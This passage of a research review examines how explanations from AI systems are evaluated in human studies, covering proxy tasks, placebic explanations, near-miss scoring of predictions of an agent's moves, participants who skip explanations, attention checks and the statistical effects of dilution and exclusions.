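Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with an almost identical design and found the same main results. This is good evidence that the results were not due to chance, but it does not show whether they hold for other decisions or explanations.

Two explanations are also very few for judging whether one task predicts another, because a coin toss would pick the better one half of the time. A stronger test would randomly assign people from one pool to predict the AI's answer or make a decision, using perhaps ten explanations, and compare how the explanations rank in each task. It would also keep other conditions equal, unlike the nutrition studies, where only the people who made predictions saw the true fat content, and they earned $2 instead of $5.

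The researchers also randomly chose which foods the AI got wrong, so participants had to catch each mistake separately. If the AI had always mistaken apples for avocados, the ingredient lists would have made the pattern obvious and might have worked better than the examples. The advantage of examples also rests on few cases. If each person saw three errors with each type of explanation, as in the proxy study, the difference between 63% and 48% is about 29 answers out of 195.

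The decision task was itself fairly artificial. People without the AI were right 46% of the time, no better than guessing. With explanations they reached 74%, but someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%. The study therefore provides little evidence about people with relevant knowledge, such as dietitians.

### Why different tasks may need different explanations

The best explanation may depend on the task because each task requires different information. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) compared three tasks in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*. In forward simulation, people predict the AI's output. In counterfactual simulation, they say whether the output would rise or fall if one feature of the input changed. In the forbidden-features task, they decide whether the AI used a feature it should have ignored,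 such as gender in a loan decision.

The explanations gave each feature a weight. If *f* is the AI, *x* an input and *w* its list of weights, then *w*·*x* is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. The researchers varied three properties:

- An explanation is faithful if the average of (*f*(*x*′) − *w*·*x*′)² is small for inputs *x*′ near *x*, so that the weights nearly reproduce the AI's output. (For yes-or-no outputs, the researchers counted disagreements instead.)
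- It is robust if ‖*w* − *w*′‖ / ‖*x* − *x*′‖ stays small for similar inputs, so that similar cases get similar explanations.
- It is sparse if few of the weights differ from zero.

Suppose a loan score generally rises with income but has small dips. For an applicant in one of these dips, a faithful explanation would give income a negative weight, while a robust one would reflect the general rise. The robust explanation is more useful for predicting the effect of a large pay rise. A faithful explanation is safer for finding out whether the AI used income at all, because it keeps even small influences.

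Nofshin and colleagues first tested the explanations on simulated users, simple programs that learned each task from ten examples. They then recruited 287 people, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks. These people did the same tasks, presented as a story about treating aliens, with ten practice cases and 30 test questions.

The simulations had predicted 17 differences between explanations. Seven appeared among all participants and 13 among the better-scoring half of each group, and none went in the opposite direction. As predicted, people did best with faithful explanations on the forbidden-features task. In counterfactual simulation, participants overall did clearly better with robust explanations than with sparse ones, but the predicted advantage of robust over faithful explanations appeared only in the better-scoring half. None of the five differences predicted for forward simulation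 under time pressure was significant among all participants.

A typical group had only ten people, so the study could easily have missed real differences. The figure of 13 is less convincing than it looks, because selecting the best scorers afterwards reduces the variation within each group. Even so, the results suggest that the problem also arises between proxy tasks, not only between proxy tasks and decisions. An explanation that suits forward simulation may not suit counterfactual simulation, although both are proxy tasks about the AI's output.

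### Explanations with nothing in them

Researchers can test what satisfaction ratings measure by giving some people placebic explanations, which sound like explanations but contain no useful information. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), online workers practised two chess tactics with an AI assistant. One placebic explanation for a recommended move was "This move is the most advantageous", which participants already knew. An informative explanation, which the researchers call actionable, was that the move attacked the king and rook at once. A third group got no explanations.

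Participants then solved puzzles without help. The score for each puzzle was

1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds).

The average score was 0.129 after actionable explanations, equivalent to solving a two-move puzzle in 30 seconds, and 0.102 after placebic ones, equivalent to 48 seconds. This difference was significant, but the survey ratings did not differ significantly. The researchers had removed 163 of the 371 test attempts, including unfinished ones, so the scores leave out many of the failures.

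In a larger study with a simpler design, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), the same team asked 189 people to choose the best age to start claiming US Social Security benefits. For someone with a long life expectancy, the actionable explanation was that claiming later would increase the monthly payments. The placebic explanation was only that claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run.

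In the test, people who had received actionable explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years. The average error was 3.05 years in the placebic group and 2.87 years in the group without explanations. The actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group. Its advantage over the group without explanations was inconclusive on this measure (p = 0.073), but it earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than that group.

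Satisfaction with the AI agent was equivalent in the two groups with explanations, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, so a satisfaction survey would not have detected the benefit of the actionable explanations. People rated the actionable explanations somewhat higher for helping them understand, but the study established neither a difference nor equivalence on this question. Better questions might still reveal more than questions about general satisfaction.

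People who were more satisfied with the practice session made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39), but average satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups. Satisfaction ratings can therefore correlate with individual performance without showing which explanation is better. The same may be true of the correlation reported in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

The two studies do not support the stronger claim that people like any explanation better than none. In the chess study, Shymanski and colleagues expected the group without explanations to be less satisfied, but it was not. In the Social Security study, placebic explanations did not significantly increase satisfaction with the practice session.

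### Participants with nothing at stake

Even a study that uses a real decision may recruit people who have no reason to care about it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found that only 12 of 41 papers tested their systems with the domain experts they were intended for.

They suggest that this helps explain contradictory findings on automation bias, the tendency to accept an AI's recommendation over one's own judgement. Five studies that found the bias used Mechanical Turk workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more tested experts on tasks that did not match their work. Three studies that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of the bias. All four studies that found little or no evidence of it also gave experts realistic tasks.

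This pattern is suggestive, but experts differ from online workers in knowledge as well as motivation. Many of the studies that found automation bias also asked people to predict future events, which is harder than assessing a present condition. Researchers could isolate the effect of stakes by giving similar people the same task and randomly varying how much they earn for accuracy.

Poor reporting makes such comparisons harder. Ziadeh and Knoche found only one study that reported how complex its task was, measured by the number of variables in the data.

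### The case for proxy tasks

Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with realistic tasks take time and money and could slow the development of new methods. Proxy tasks are cheaper partly because researchers can check a prediction against the AI's output at once, whereas they might have to wait years to learn whether a loan officer made a good decision.

Proxy tasks can also measure understanding of the AI separately from skill at making the decision. An experienced loan officer might decide well without understanding the AI. Nofshin and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people could not do properly without the explanation. They also borrowed the alien story from earlier studies so that nobody could rely on medical knowledge. Some people also face these tasks in practice. An employee who checks a lending system for illegal use of gender has to solve the forbidden-features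 task, and a rejected applicant may want to know what change would get the loan approved.

A proxy task has these advantages only if people need the explanation to do well. Participants in the nutrition study knew the true fat content, so they could have scored 75% by ignoring the explanations and always predicting that the AI would be right. They averaged 64%. The way researchers score predictions therefore matters as much as the decision to ask for them.

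Researchers could still use a cheap prediction test to choose which explanations to try in a more expensive decision study, but they should be cautious about rejecting explanations at that stage. Requiring an average above 75% in the nutrition study would have ruled out both types of explanation, although explanations later raised accuracy by 6 percentage points in the decision study.

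## One group of participants, three tasks: measuring predictions of an agent's moves

A prediction test can help researchers choose between explanations only if its scores are informative. Most studies mark each prediction as right or wrong. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, a 2024 preprint by Koujalgi and colleagues, proposed giving credit for near misses instead. They tried this with 86 people, who also ranked and compared agents in the same session.

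### Three tasks in two hours

The participants came from Oregon State University, and none of them studied computer science. They watched the same 9-by-4 board game that Dodge and colleagues had used, played by agents damaged in the same way. The researchers randomly gave each person one of eight combinations of the three move-score charts, from none to all three.

Each task had four games, and everyone saw the same moves in a given task. Participants had 5 minutes for each of the first three games and 9.5 minutes for the last. The software then locked until a researcher announced a password, so nobody could watch more games than the others, as some people had in the ranking study.

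In the prediction task, participants watched an agent called Sky play three games against different opponents. During the next game, they predicted four of Sky's moves and explained their reasons. They could look at the charts for Sky's earlier moves, but saw nothing about the next move until they had answered.

### Why right-or-wrong scores are hard to compare

The board has 36 squares, so a random guess is right about one time in 36, or slightly more often once pieces fill some squares. (The preprint gives 144 possible moves in one place, but this multiplies the 36 squares by the four pieces in a row needed to win.) In Four Towers, the game used in the earlier experiment by Anderson and colleagues, the agent commanded a tank surrounded by four quadrants. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damaging friends. The agent chose which quadrant to attack, so a random guess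 is right one time in four.

Over ten predictions, the chance that a guesser gets none right is

(35/36)¹⁰ ≈ 75% in the board game and (3/4)¹⁰ ≈ 6% in Four Towers.

We can therefore learn little about someone from a score of zero in the first study, but even a guesser would rarely score zero in the second. Getting 25% correct is no better than guessing in Four Towers, but about nine times better than guessing in the board game.

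Researchers could adjust for guessing, but not for how hard the chosen positions are. Of the 86 participants, 10 correctly predicted the first of Sky's four moves, 3 the second, 3 the third and 80 the fourth, which won the game. (A figure caption in the preprint implies 77 for the fourth.) Accuracy therefore ranged from 3% to 93% with the same participants and the same agent. Two studies could reach opposite conclusions about how predictable an agent is just because they stopped the game at different moments.

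Such extreme results also hide differences within a study. If almost everyone is wrong, a useful explanation shows no advantage over a useless one. Researchers call this a floor effect, or a ceiling effect when almost everyone is right. With right-or-wrong scoring, Koujalgi and colleagues found no significant differences between their eight groups.

### Credit for near misses

Their alternative uses the agent's own opinion of each move. Let *V*(*a*) be the score that the agent gives to move *a*, and *R*(*a*) the rank of that score, with 1 for the highest. If the agent chooses move *c* and a participant predicts move *g*, then

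Loss in Value = *V*(*c*) − *V*(*g*)

Loss in Rank = *R*(*g*) − *R*(*c*).

Both are zero for a correct prediction. (The preprint subtracts the ranks in the opposite order, which would make the losses negative, but it reports them as positive.)

The third measure, modified rank-biased overlap (mRBO), scores a group. It treats predictions as votes and lists the moves from most to fewest votes, leaving out moves that nobody predicted. It then compares this list, *S*, with the agent's ranking of all *k* moves, *T*. If *S_d* and *T_d* are the top *d* entries of each list, their overlap is

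O(*d*) = |*S_d* ∩ *T_d*| / min(*d*, |*S*|),

and the score is

mRBO = (1 − *p*) × [O(1) + *p*O(2) + … + *p*^(*k*−1) O(*k*)] + *p*^*k* O(*k*).

The number *p*, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight the top places get. Perfect agreement gives a score of 1.

The first decision in Four Towers shows how the measures differ. The agent expected 31, −28, −284 and −313 points from its four options, and chose the first. Suppose a participant predicted the third:

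- Right-or-wrong scoring gives 0.
- Loss in Value is 31 − (−284) = 315 points.
- Loss in Rank is 3 − 1 = 2.
- For mRBO, suppose this person is one of ten, of whom six predicted the first option, three the third and one the second. The top entries of the two lists agree, the top two have one option in common, and the lists contain the same options from then on. With *p* = 0.9, the score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.09 × ½ + 0.081 × 1 + 0.0729 × 1 + 0.6561 × 1 = 0.955.

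Someone who predicted the second option would have a Loss in Value of 59 and a Loss in Rank of 1. Predicting the third option instead would double the Loss in Rank but increase the Loss in Value more than fivefold. Loss in Value is usually more informative here, because the agent scored the first two options fairly close together and the others far lower. Loss in Rank is easier to use when an agent's scores have no natural meaning.

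Loss in Value can still be low when a participant misunderstands the agent. If the agent scores a blocking move at 0.20 and an attacking move at 0.19, a participant who predicts the attacking move because they wrongly think the agent favours attacking loses only 0.01. Participants' written reasons could reveal the misunderstanding.

The group measure has more serious problems. It uses only the order in which the votes rank the options, so nine votes to one counts the same as six to four. If everyone in a group predicted the worst of four options, the formula would still give 0.73 with *p* = 0.9. The preprint reports scores as low as 0.55 for Four Towers, so the researchers apparently calculated some scores differently. The measure also produces one number for the whole group, which leaves no variation between people for an ordinary statistical test.

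### What the new scores showed

The table gives average losses in the board game, where lower is better.

| Charts shown | Loss in Rank, first prediction | Loss in Rank, all four | Loss in Value, all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 4.4 | 0.056 |
| Through-Time | 5.1 | 4.6 | 0.071 |
| On-the-Board | 7.2 | 4.2 | 0.053 |
| Best-to-Worst | 7.1 | 3.9 | 0.077 |
| Through-Time and On-the-Board | 9.6 | 4.3 | 0.054 |
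| Through-Time and Best-to-Worst | 6.5 | 4.2 | 0.065 |
| On-the-Board and Best-to-Worst | 15.4 | 5.9 | 0.067 |
| All three | 6.8 | 4.1 | 0.070 |

Koujalgi and colleagues found one significant difference, in Loss in Rank on the first prediction (p = 0.042). It came from the 13 people who saw On-the-Board and Best-to-Worst together. They did little better than random guessing, which would give an average loss of about 16.5 with 34 squares free. Without them, the other seven groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.68).

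This is weak evidence that the two charts interfere with each other. If researchers test four predictions separately and there is no real effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is still about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴), and this study also tried several measures. Koujalgi and colleagues acknowledge that their method only raised the number of significant differences from zero to one, and that floor and ceiling effects remained.

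The choice of measure can also reverse a conclusion. Over all four predictions, the Best-to-Worst group did best of the eight groups by rank and worst by value. The fourth prediction caused this reversal, because missing a winning move greatly increases Loss in Value. Without that prediction, the group would also have had the lowest average Loss in Value. Nearly everyone predicted the winning move, so one or two bad answers in a group of about ten people probably moved it from first to last by value.

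The researchers then reanalysed the Four Towers data. Besides saliency maps, that study had tested reward bars, which break down the points the agent expects from an action by type, such as points for damaging an enemy fort. The four groups did not differ significantly in Loss in Rank (p = 0.59) or Loss in Value (p = 0.87). All four tied for the best mRBO score on five of the 14 decisions.

Another task had already shown a difference among the same participants. After the last decision, Anderson and colleagues asked them to describe how the agent worked and marked their answers against a list of concepts. Those who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005). The prediction task showed no such benefit, so the conclusion of a study with only one of these tasks would have depended on which it used.

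However, the description task may have favoured the explanations. One of its four main concepts was that the agent tries to maximise its score, which reward bars show almost directly. Of the 46 people who mentioned this, 36 had seen the bars. They may have understood the agent better or just repeated what was on the screen.

Opposite effects also cancel out in the overall prediction score. On three decisions, people with both explanations were the least accurate and people with neither were the most accurate, apparently because those with both had too much to take in. On decisions involving enemy tanks, people who had seen reward bars did better than those who had not. They could learn from the bars that the agent attacked tanks only when there was no other enemy.

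### Whom an explanation helps, and when

Such opposite effects are a reason to look at individual predictions and at different kinds of people. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues did this in *Loss in Value* (2025) with 69 people who had no background in AI, each of whom made 17 predictions over three games of the same type. The original explanations were shown to 34 of them, and the other 35 saw a version that designers had revised to suit a wider range of problem-solving styles. Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues had warned in *Improving User Mental Models of XAI Systems with an Inclusive Design Approach* (2024) that without such inclusive design, better explanations might not work well for everyone.

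Right-or-wrong scores differed visibly between the versions on only one of the 17 predictions, while Loss in Value differed on six. The researchers found that much of the pattern in these six was explained by a new list of the agent's top five moves, which showed the options for its previous move. On three predictions the game continued much as before, so an option from the list was usually a good answer. On the other three, the latest move had changed the game and the list was out of date. On those three, people with the revised version chose a move from the list significantly more often than people who had never seen it.

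This is the most useful result in the study because it identifies a fault that designers can fix. An average over all 17 predictions could have hidden the fault. Loss in Value helped show which predictions needed a closer look, but the researchers found the cause by checking which squares people chose and what they wrote.

The researchers also divided participants by problem-solving style. They called participants Abi-like if they had at least three of five traits, including caution about technology and a preference for gathering information comprehensively, and Tim-like otherwise. On the last of the six predictions, the revised explanations had opposite effects on the two groups. Across both versions, women had significantly smaller errors than men, a difference that did not appear in right-or-wrong scores.

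Most of the comparisons by style are less certain than the gender result. Hamid and colleagues generally judged them from boxplots, which show the median and the middle half of the scores, without statistical tests. With 17 predictions and several ways to divide 69 people, some boxes will differ by chance. Boxplots can also hide differences in right-or-wrong scores. If 30% of one group and 45% of another are correct, their boxes look identical, with a median of 0 and an upper edge at 1. Comparing percentages would have been a fairer test of the old method.

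Hamid and colleagues also ignored the sign of each loss, because the agent sometimes chose a move that it had scored lower than another. Predicting the higher-scoring move therefore counted as an error, although it was a reasonable answer.

### What studies need to have in common

According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, studies with people typically examine a single method or use, so their results provide little evidence about the field as a whole. The paper calls for standard measures and procedures. Two studies can be easier to compare if they share even one element, depending on which element it is.

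Suppose people correctly predict 70% of an agent's moves with chart A and 60% without it. In another study, people correctly predict 55% with chart B and 40% without it. Chart B improved predictions more, by 15 points compared with 10, although the score with chart A was higher. Readers can compare these gains because both studies used the same task and included a group without explanations. The comparison is still uncertain if one study used harder positions, and it would be impossible if the second study had used a ranking task.

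The real studies overlap in different ways, as the next table shows for the 86-person study.

| Compared with | In common | Different |
|---|---|---|
| The ten-person ranking study | Game, charts, method of making agents | Task and score |
| Four Towers | Prediction task and, after the reanalysis, the measures | Game, agents, explanations |
| Hamid and colleagues | Type of game, prediction task, Loss in Value | Positions and versions of the explanations |

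Researchers can keep the charts the same and change the task to test whether a chart that helps people rank agents also helps them predict moves. They can also keep the task the same and change the explanation to see which one helps more. Sharing only a measure is less useful because its range can vary between domains. Loss in Value runs from 0 to 2 in the board game, but to several hundred points in Four Towers. Dividing each loss by the average loss from guessing would put both on one scale, where 1 means no better than guessing, though differences in difficulty would remain.

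The 86-person study could go further, because the same people also ranked agents. Dodge's dissertation probably contains these ranking results, since its follow-up study had the same eight groups and only one more participant. No journal or conference paper on the ranking or comparison results has turned up. Dodge's October 2023 publication list includes none, but one could have appeared since.

If the same participants did both tasks, the group with Through-Time and On-the-Board was the best of the eight at ranking but only sixth on the first prediction. A researcher using just one of these tasks would have recommended that pair of charts only if the task was ranking. The differences between groups on both tasks are mostly within chance, so they don't show that ranking and prediction need different charts. A better test would check whether the people who ranked well also predicted well,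 which needs each person's scores on both tasks.

### The price of adding tasks

The extra tasks gave participants more chances to learn about the charts and the agents before they made their predictions. Koujalgi and colleagues collected participants' notes after each task and handed out blank forms, but people could still remember what they had learned.

Because the tasks came in random order, participants had done an average of one other task before the prediction task. Suppose each earlier task raises prediction accuracy by 3 percentage points, whichever chart a participant has. Every group's average would then be about 3 points higher than in a study with only the prediction task. The differences between charts would stay the same, but the results would be harder to compare with those of such a study.

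Random order does not solve the problem if practice helps people more with some charts than with others. Suppose an earlier task adds 3 points to scores with chart A and 9 points to scores with chart B, and new users score equally well with both. Chart B will then look 6 points better. That result may be right for a tool that people use every day, but it is wrong for a tool that they use once.

Researchers can avoid the problem by analysing only the task that each person did first. In this study, about 29 people would have started with the predictions, or three to four in each of the eight groups. Checking whether order mattered for each chart would be just as difficult, since the six possible orders of three tasks, across eight groups, make 48 combinations for 86 people. A study designed to do this would need far more participants or fewer charts.

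Random assignment was also weaker for the groups with several charts, because participants could ignore some of them. The poor result for On-the-Board and Best-to-Worst could mean that people struggled to combine the two charts, or that many used neither.

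## Explanations that participants did not read

Koujalgi and colleagues could not tell which charts their participants had used. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), at the University of Bremen, learned more about what their participants had used, partly by accident. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, they set out to compare ways of presenting explanations and assumed that participants would read all of them. When the data showed that participants had not, they instead examined how people had used the explanations. They chose their questions after seeing the data, so their answers are more tentative than those of a planned test.

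### Which students will drop out?

The participants came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for paid studies. Each person saw the records of 15 real students at a Portuguese university, including grades, family background and debts, and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice, without being told whether they were right.

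The analysis covers 283 people. Of these, 72 saw only the suggestion, while the others also saw an explanation of how much each item in the record counted for or against it. The explanation was red and green highlighting for 74 people, a text for 74 and a bar chart for 63.

The researchers wanted an AI that made some mistakes, but even simple models were right more than 95% of the time. In the first round they therefore used a simulated AI that was right on 11 of the 15 cases, and worked backwards from each suggestion to an explanation. In the second round they trained a real model but restricted its training until it was no more accurate than the simulated one. They calculated its explanations with SHAP, a common method for dividing a prediction among the input features.

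The highlighting and no-explanation groups took part in the first round, and the text and bar-chart groups took part in the second. Comparing the text group with the no-explanation group therefore also means comparing two AIs, two ways of producing explanations and two separately recruited sets of people.

Accuracy rose from 65.5% for first choices to 72.3% for final ones, a statistically significant gain. However, accepting every suggestion would have given 73.3%, so participants could have improved this much without looking at an explanation. The accuracy figures also pool all four groups, including the one that had no explanation.

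### Viewing time and changes of mind

Spillner and colleagues report that participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases, but they do not state whether this figure includes the group that had only a suggestion to read.

They fitted two statistical models. The first predicts the logarithm of the viewing time, which is the time between seeing the suggestion and making the final choice, so each effect multiplies the viewing time. The second covers only cases in which the AI disagreed with the person's first choice. It predicts the odds that the person switched to the AI's answer, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of switching. Both models allow for some people being slower or more easily persuaded than others, and for some cases being harder.

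| Factor | Viewing time multiplied by | Odds of switching multiplied by (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting, compared with no explanation | 1.9 | 1.5 (0.6 to 3.4) |
| Bar chart, compared with no explanation | 3.2 | 4.9 (1.2 to 20.7) |
| Text, compared with no explanation | 4.0 | 6.5 (2.0 to 21.7) |
| AI agreed with the first choice | 0.54 | Not applicable |
| Slower first choice, per unit of log time | 1.26 | 0.82 (0.70 to 0.97) |
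| Longer viewing time, per unit of log time | Not applicable | 1.13 (0.97 to 1.32) |

Viewing time almost halved when the AI agreed with the person. People viewed the text and the bar chart longest, but these also took longest to read, so a longer viewing time does not mean closer attention.

Differences between people account for only about a quarter of the variation that the first model leaves unexplained. Most of the rest arises because the same person was quick on one case and slow on another. The participants therefore did not divide neatly into those who read explanations and those who didn't.

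When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. The paper describes people given a text explanation as 6.5 times as likely to switch as people given none, but 6.5 is an odds ratio. If 30% of people would switch without an explanation, multiplying the odds by 6.5 raises the share to 74%, about 2.5 times as many. The 6.5 figure also applies only to people with no experience of AI. For those with experience, the statistical model's odds ratio is 6.5 × 0.28, or about 1.8.

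Much of this effect seems to have been persuasion, regardless of whether the AI was right. Among people without AI experience, those who saw a text switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and in 73.3% when it was wrong. People with AI experience who saw a text did somewhat better, switching in 51.1% of cases when the AI was right and in 36.9% when it was wrong.

Explanations could also expose a mistake that the person and the AI have both made. The published rates imply that both were wrong in somewhat over a tenth of all cases. People abandoned an answer the AI had endorsed in only 0.68% of cases, so they corrected very few of these shared mistakes.

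### What the hidden instruction can show

In the second round, one explanation contained an attention check, an instruction that people should follow correctly if they are paying attention. The instruction was to choose the wrong answer, against both the student's record and the AI's suggestion. Only 13% of participants followed it. This figure covers only people who later passed an ordinary attention check in the final questionnaire that stated which answer to pick.

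The check covered only one of the 15 cases, the easiest one, so it does not show that 87% of participants ignored the explanations throughout. In that case, every participant's first choice was correct and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to read on. Spillner and colleagues also judged that they had hidden the instruction too well.

To pass the check, participants also had to obey the instruction, so someone who read it, took it for a system fault and gave the correct answer instead would have failed. Others may have understood the main points of the explanation without reaching the instruction. Still, the check shows that few people read all of an explanation when it supported what they already thought.

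Quick answers were also not a sign of carelessness. First choices were correct between 63% and 67% of the time, however long people took. If many participants had clicked at random to finish sooner, the fastest choices should have been correct close to 50% of the time.

### How unread explanations shrink a result

Suppose that a share *c* of the participants who receive an explanation use it, that it changes their average score by *D*, and that it changes the average score of the others by *D*₀. The measured difference from a group with no explanation is then

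measured effect = *cD* + (1 − *c*)*D*₀.

If the explanation has no effect on people who don't use it, *D*₀ is zero and the measured effect is *cD*, the intention-to-treat effect from the start of the report. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, derive the same result for survey experiments. It requires random assignment, a treatment that makes no one less engaged, and no average effect on people who would not engage with the treatment.

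Dilution raises the number of participants needed even faster than it reduces the effect. With *n* people in each of two groups and scores with a standard deviation of *σ*, the standard error of the difference between the averages is *σ*√(2/*n*). To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level, researchers need the effect to be about 2.8 standard errors:

*cD* = 2.8*σ*√(2/*n*), so *n* = 15.7*σ*² / (*c*²*D*²).

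The required sample grows as 1/*c*², where *c* is the share of participants who use the explanation. Suppose an explanation adds 10 points for people who use it, and scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. If everyone uses the explanation, the study needs 63 people per group. If only half do (*c* = 0.5), the measured effect falls to 5 points and the study needs 251 people per group, about four times as many.

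Economists face the same problem when people don't take up a programme they are offered. J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials on poverty, calculates that with 25% take-up, researchers must offer the treatment to 16 times as many people as they would with full take-up. With 10% take-up the factor is 100, according to Development Impact's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*. If only the 13% who passed the hidden check had ever used an explanation, the factor would be about 59. Several of the studies described earlier had around ten people per group, too few to detect most effects even if every participant had read all the explanations.

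An AI explanation may affect even participants who do not read it. A long text can make an AI look well informed to someone who only glances at it, and Spillner and colleagues ask whether the presence of an explanation influenced their participants. Suppose half of a group read the explanation and gain 10 points, while the other half are impressed by its length, accept more bad advice and lose 4 points. The measured effect is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 points. Dividing by 0.5, which assumes that unread explanations have no effect, gives 6 points for the readers instead of 10. A third group that sees a text of the same length with nothing useful in it, like the placebic explanations in the chess study, would help researchers separate the effect of reading an explanation from the effect of its presence.

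### Why removing fast participants can bias the result

In the Bremen study, excluding people who answered too quickly to have read anything would have removed some of the best answers. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than twenty seconds. These figures count answers, not people. The quick choices were probably more accurate because people decided quickly when the case was easy and the AI agreed with them.

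Removing fast answers can also create a difference between groups where none exists, because the explanation slows people down. In the invented example below, the explanation makes everyone take four times as long and has no effect on accuracy. Half of each group are confident and half are unsure.

| Group | Confident half | Unsure half | Average for everyone | Average without answers under 5 seconds |
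|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% right, 3 seconds | 60% right, 8 seconds | 70% | 60% |
| Text | 80% right, 12 seconds | 60% right, 32 seconds | 70% | 70% |

The five-second rule removes all the confident people from the first group and nobody from the second, so a useless text appears to add 10 points. Random assignment made the two groups alike, but the rule undoes this by selecting people on behaviour that the treatment has changed. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, show that such exclusions can lead to serious bias. (A manipulation check tests whether participants took in the treatment.)

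Filtering participants by the hidden instruction would have been even worse. People without an explanation could not take this check, so researchers would have compared about 18 unusually thorough readers with 72 unfiltered participants. Any advantage for the readers might have come from their thoroughness rather than the explanation.

The ordinary attention check also came after the explanations, and only in the second round, so it filtered only the text and bar-chart groups. Each group started with 75 people. Before the analysis, the bar-chart group lost 12 and the text group lost one, a split that would happen by chance about once in 300 times. The ordinary check probably accounts for all 13 losses, because Spillner and colleagues report that 8.7% of participants failed it, which would be 13 of the 150 people in the second round. The 63 people who remained in the bar-chart group may therefore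 be more attentive than the 75 who started.

Researchers can avoid this bias by testing attention before participants see any explanation and applying the same rule to every group. However, an early check may make participants warier, and it cannot show who later read the explanation.

### Estimating engagement from imperfect checks

Attention checks also misclassify some individuals. In one experiment that Nakamura and Imai reanalyse, between 69% and 81% of respondents passed each of four checks, and the results of any two checks correlated only moderately (0.41 to 0.47). In another, people read tips for spotting false news and then answered three questions about them. About 82% got each question right, but only 66% got all three. Some who missed one question had presumably still understood most of the tips.

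An error in the estimate of *c* causes an error in the estimated effect on users. Suppose the measured effect is 5 points. If we estimate that 66% of people engaged with the treatment, the estimated effect on them is 5/0.66 = 7.6 points, but if the true share is 80%, the effect is only 6.3 points.

Nakamura and Imai show how to estimate the share of engaged participants from three imperfect checks, without classifying each participant as engaged or not. Three pass-or-fail checks have eight possible patterns of results. The frequencies of these patterns add up to 100%, so seven of them are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the share of engaged participants and, for each check, the pass rates of engaged and unengaged participants. Researchers can therefore solve for the share. In the false-news experiment, the estimated share was higher than the proportion who passed all three checks,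 so the estimated effect on engaged participants was smaller than under the standard correction.

The method works only if the results of the checks are correlated solely because of engagement and background characteristics measured beforehand. In a study of explanations, three questions about the same chart might violate this assumption, because someone who misreads the axis would get all three wrong despite having studied the chart. The method also treats each participant as either engaged or not, which fits poorly with participants who read one explanation closely and skip the next.

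### Help from other AI tools

Participants may also use tools that the researchers did not provide. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *More than a Judge*, studied 20 people who test apps and report faults through an online platform. An AI system assessed their reports and identified what was missing or unclear. Of the 17 testers who completed a questionnaire afterwards, 16 had also used other AI tools during the tasks, 13 occasionally and three frequently. They mostly used these tools to organise ideas, understand the app and its requirements, and polish their wording. Only one said that the tools had greatly influenced the final reports.

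Wang and colleagues call testers' use of other tools a "real but bounded confound". Its effect depends on whether the two groups of ten used such tools to the same extent, but the published answers pool both groups. On a new app, testers who had already received feedback scored 87.5 for the writing in their first reports, and those who had not scored 79.0. If the feedback led some testers to ask a chatbot to fix their wording, part of the 8.5-point difference came from the chatbot.

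Excluding one participant from a small group can also change the results. In this study, the feedback group was 3.4 points behind on coverage of the app's functions, but 0.7 points ahead after the researchers removed one very low scorer. They made no such adjustment to the writing scores, where removing the other group's lowest scorer would have cut the feedback group's lead from 8.5 points to 4.3.

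Recent estimates of how often paid online participants use AI range from 1% to 84%. The largest study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their study submissions. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) flagged participants in a mid-2025 privacy survey who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. Two other estimates rely on self-reports, one from a German survey in *Hybrid Panels* (2026) and the other from a 2025 study cited in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026).

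| Source | Who | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | 408 weekly ChatGPT users on Prolific | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1.0% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | The same 408 people | People who had ever had such help | 68.4% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | 504 Prolific workers, asked directly | People who admitted ever using AI for a study | 11.3% |
| Xu and Malkin | 50 people on Prolific | People flagged in one survey | 8% |
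| Xu and Malkin | 49 people on Mechanical Turk | People flagged in one survey | 83.7% |
| *Hybrid Panels* | 1,201 people in Germany | People who reported using AI to write or choose answers | 6% |
| Study cited in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* | Workers on a large crowdsourcing platform | People who reported using AI for open-ended questions | 34% |

The first two rows describe the same people. Most of them had used ChatGPT for a study at some point, but very few of their submissions involved it, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those that did. For a single study on Prolific, the 1% figure is more relevant. It is probably somewhat low for these workers, because three-quarters of them also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers did not have. But people who use ChatGPT every week may also use chatbots for studies more often than Prolific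 workers in general.

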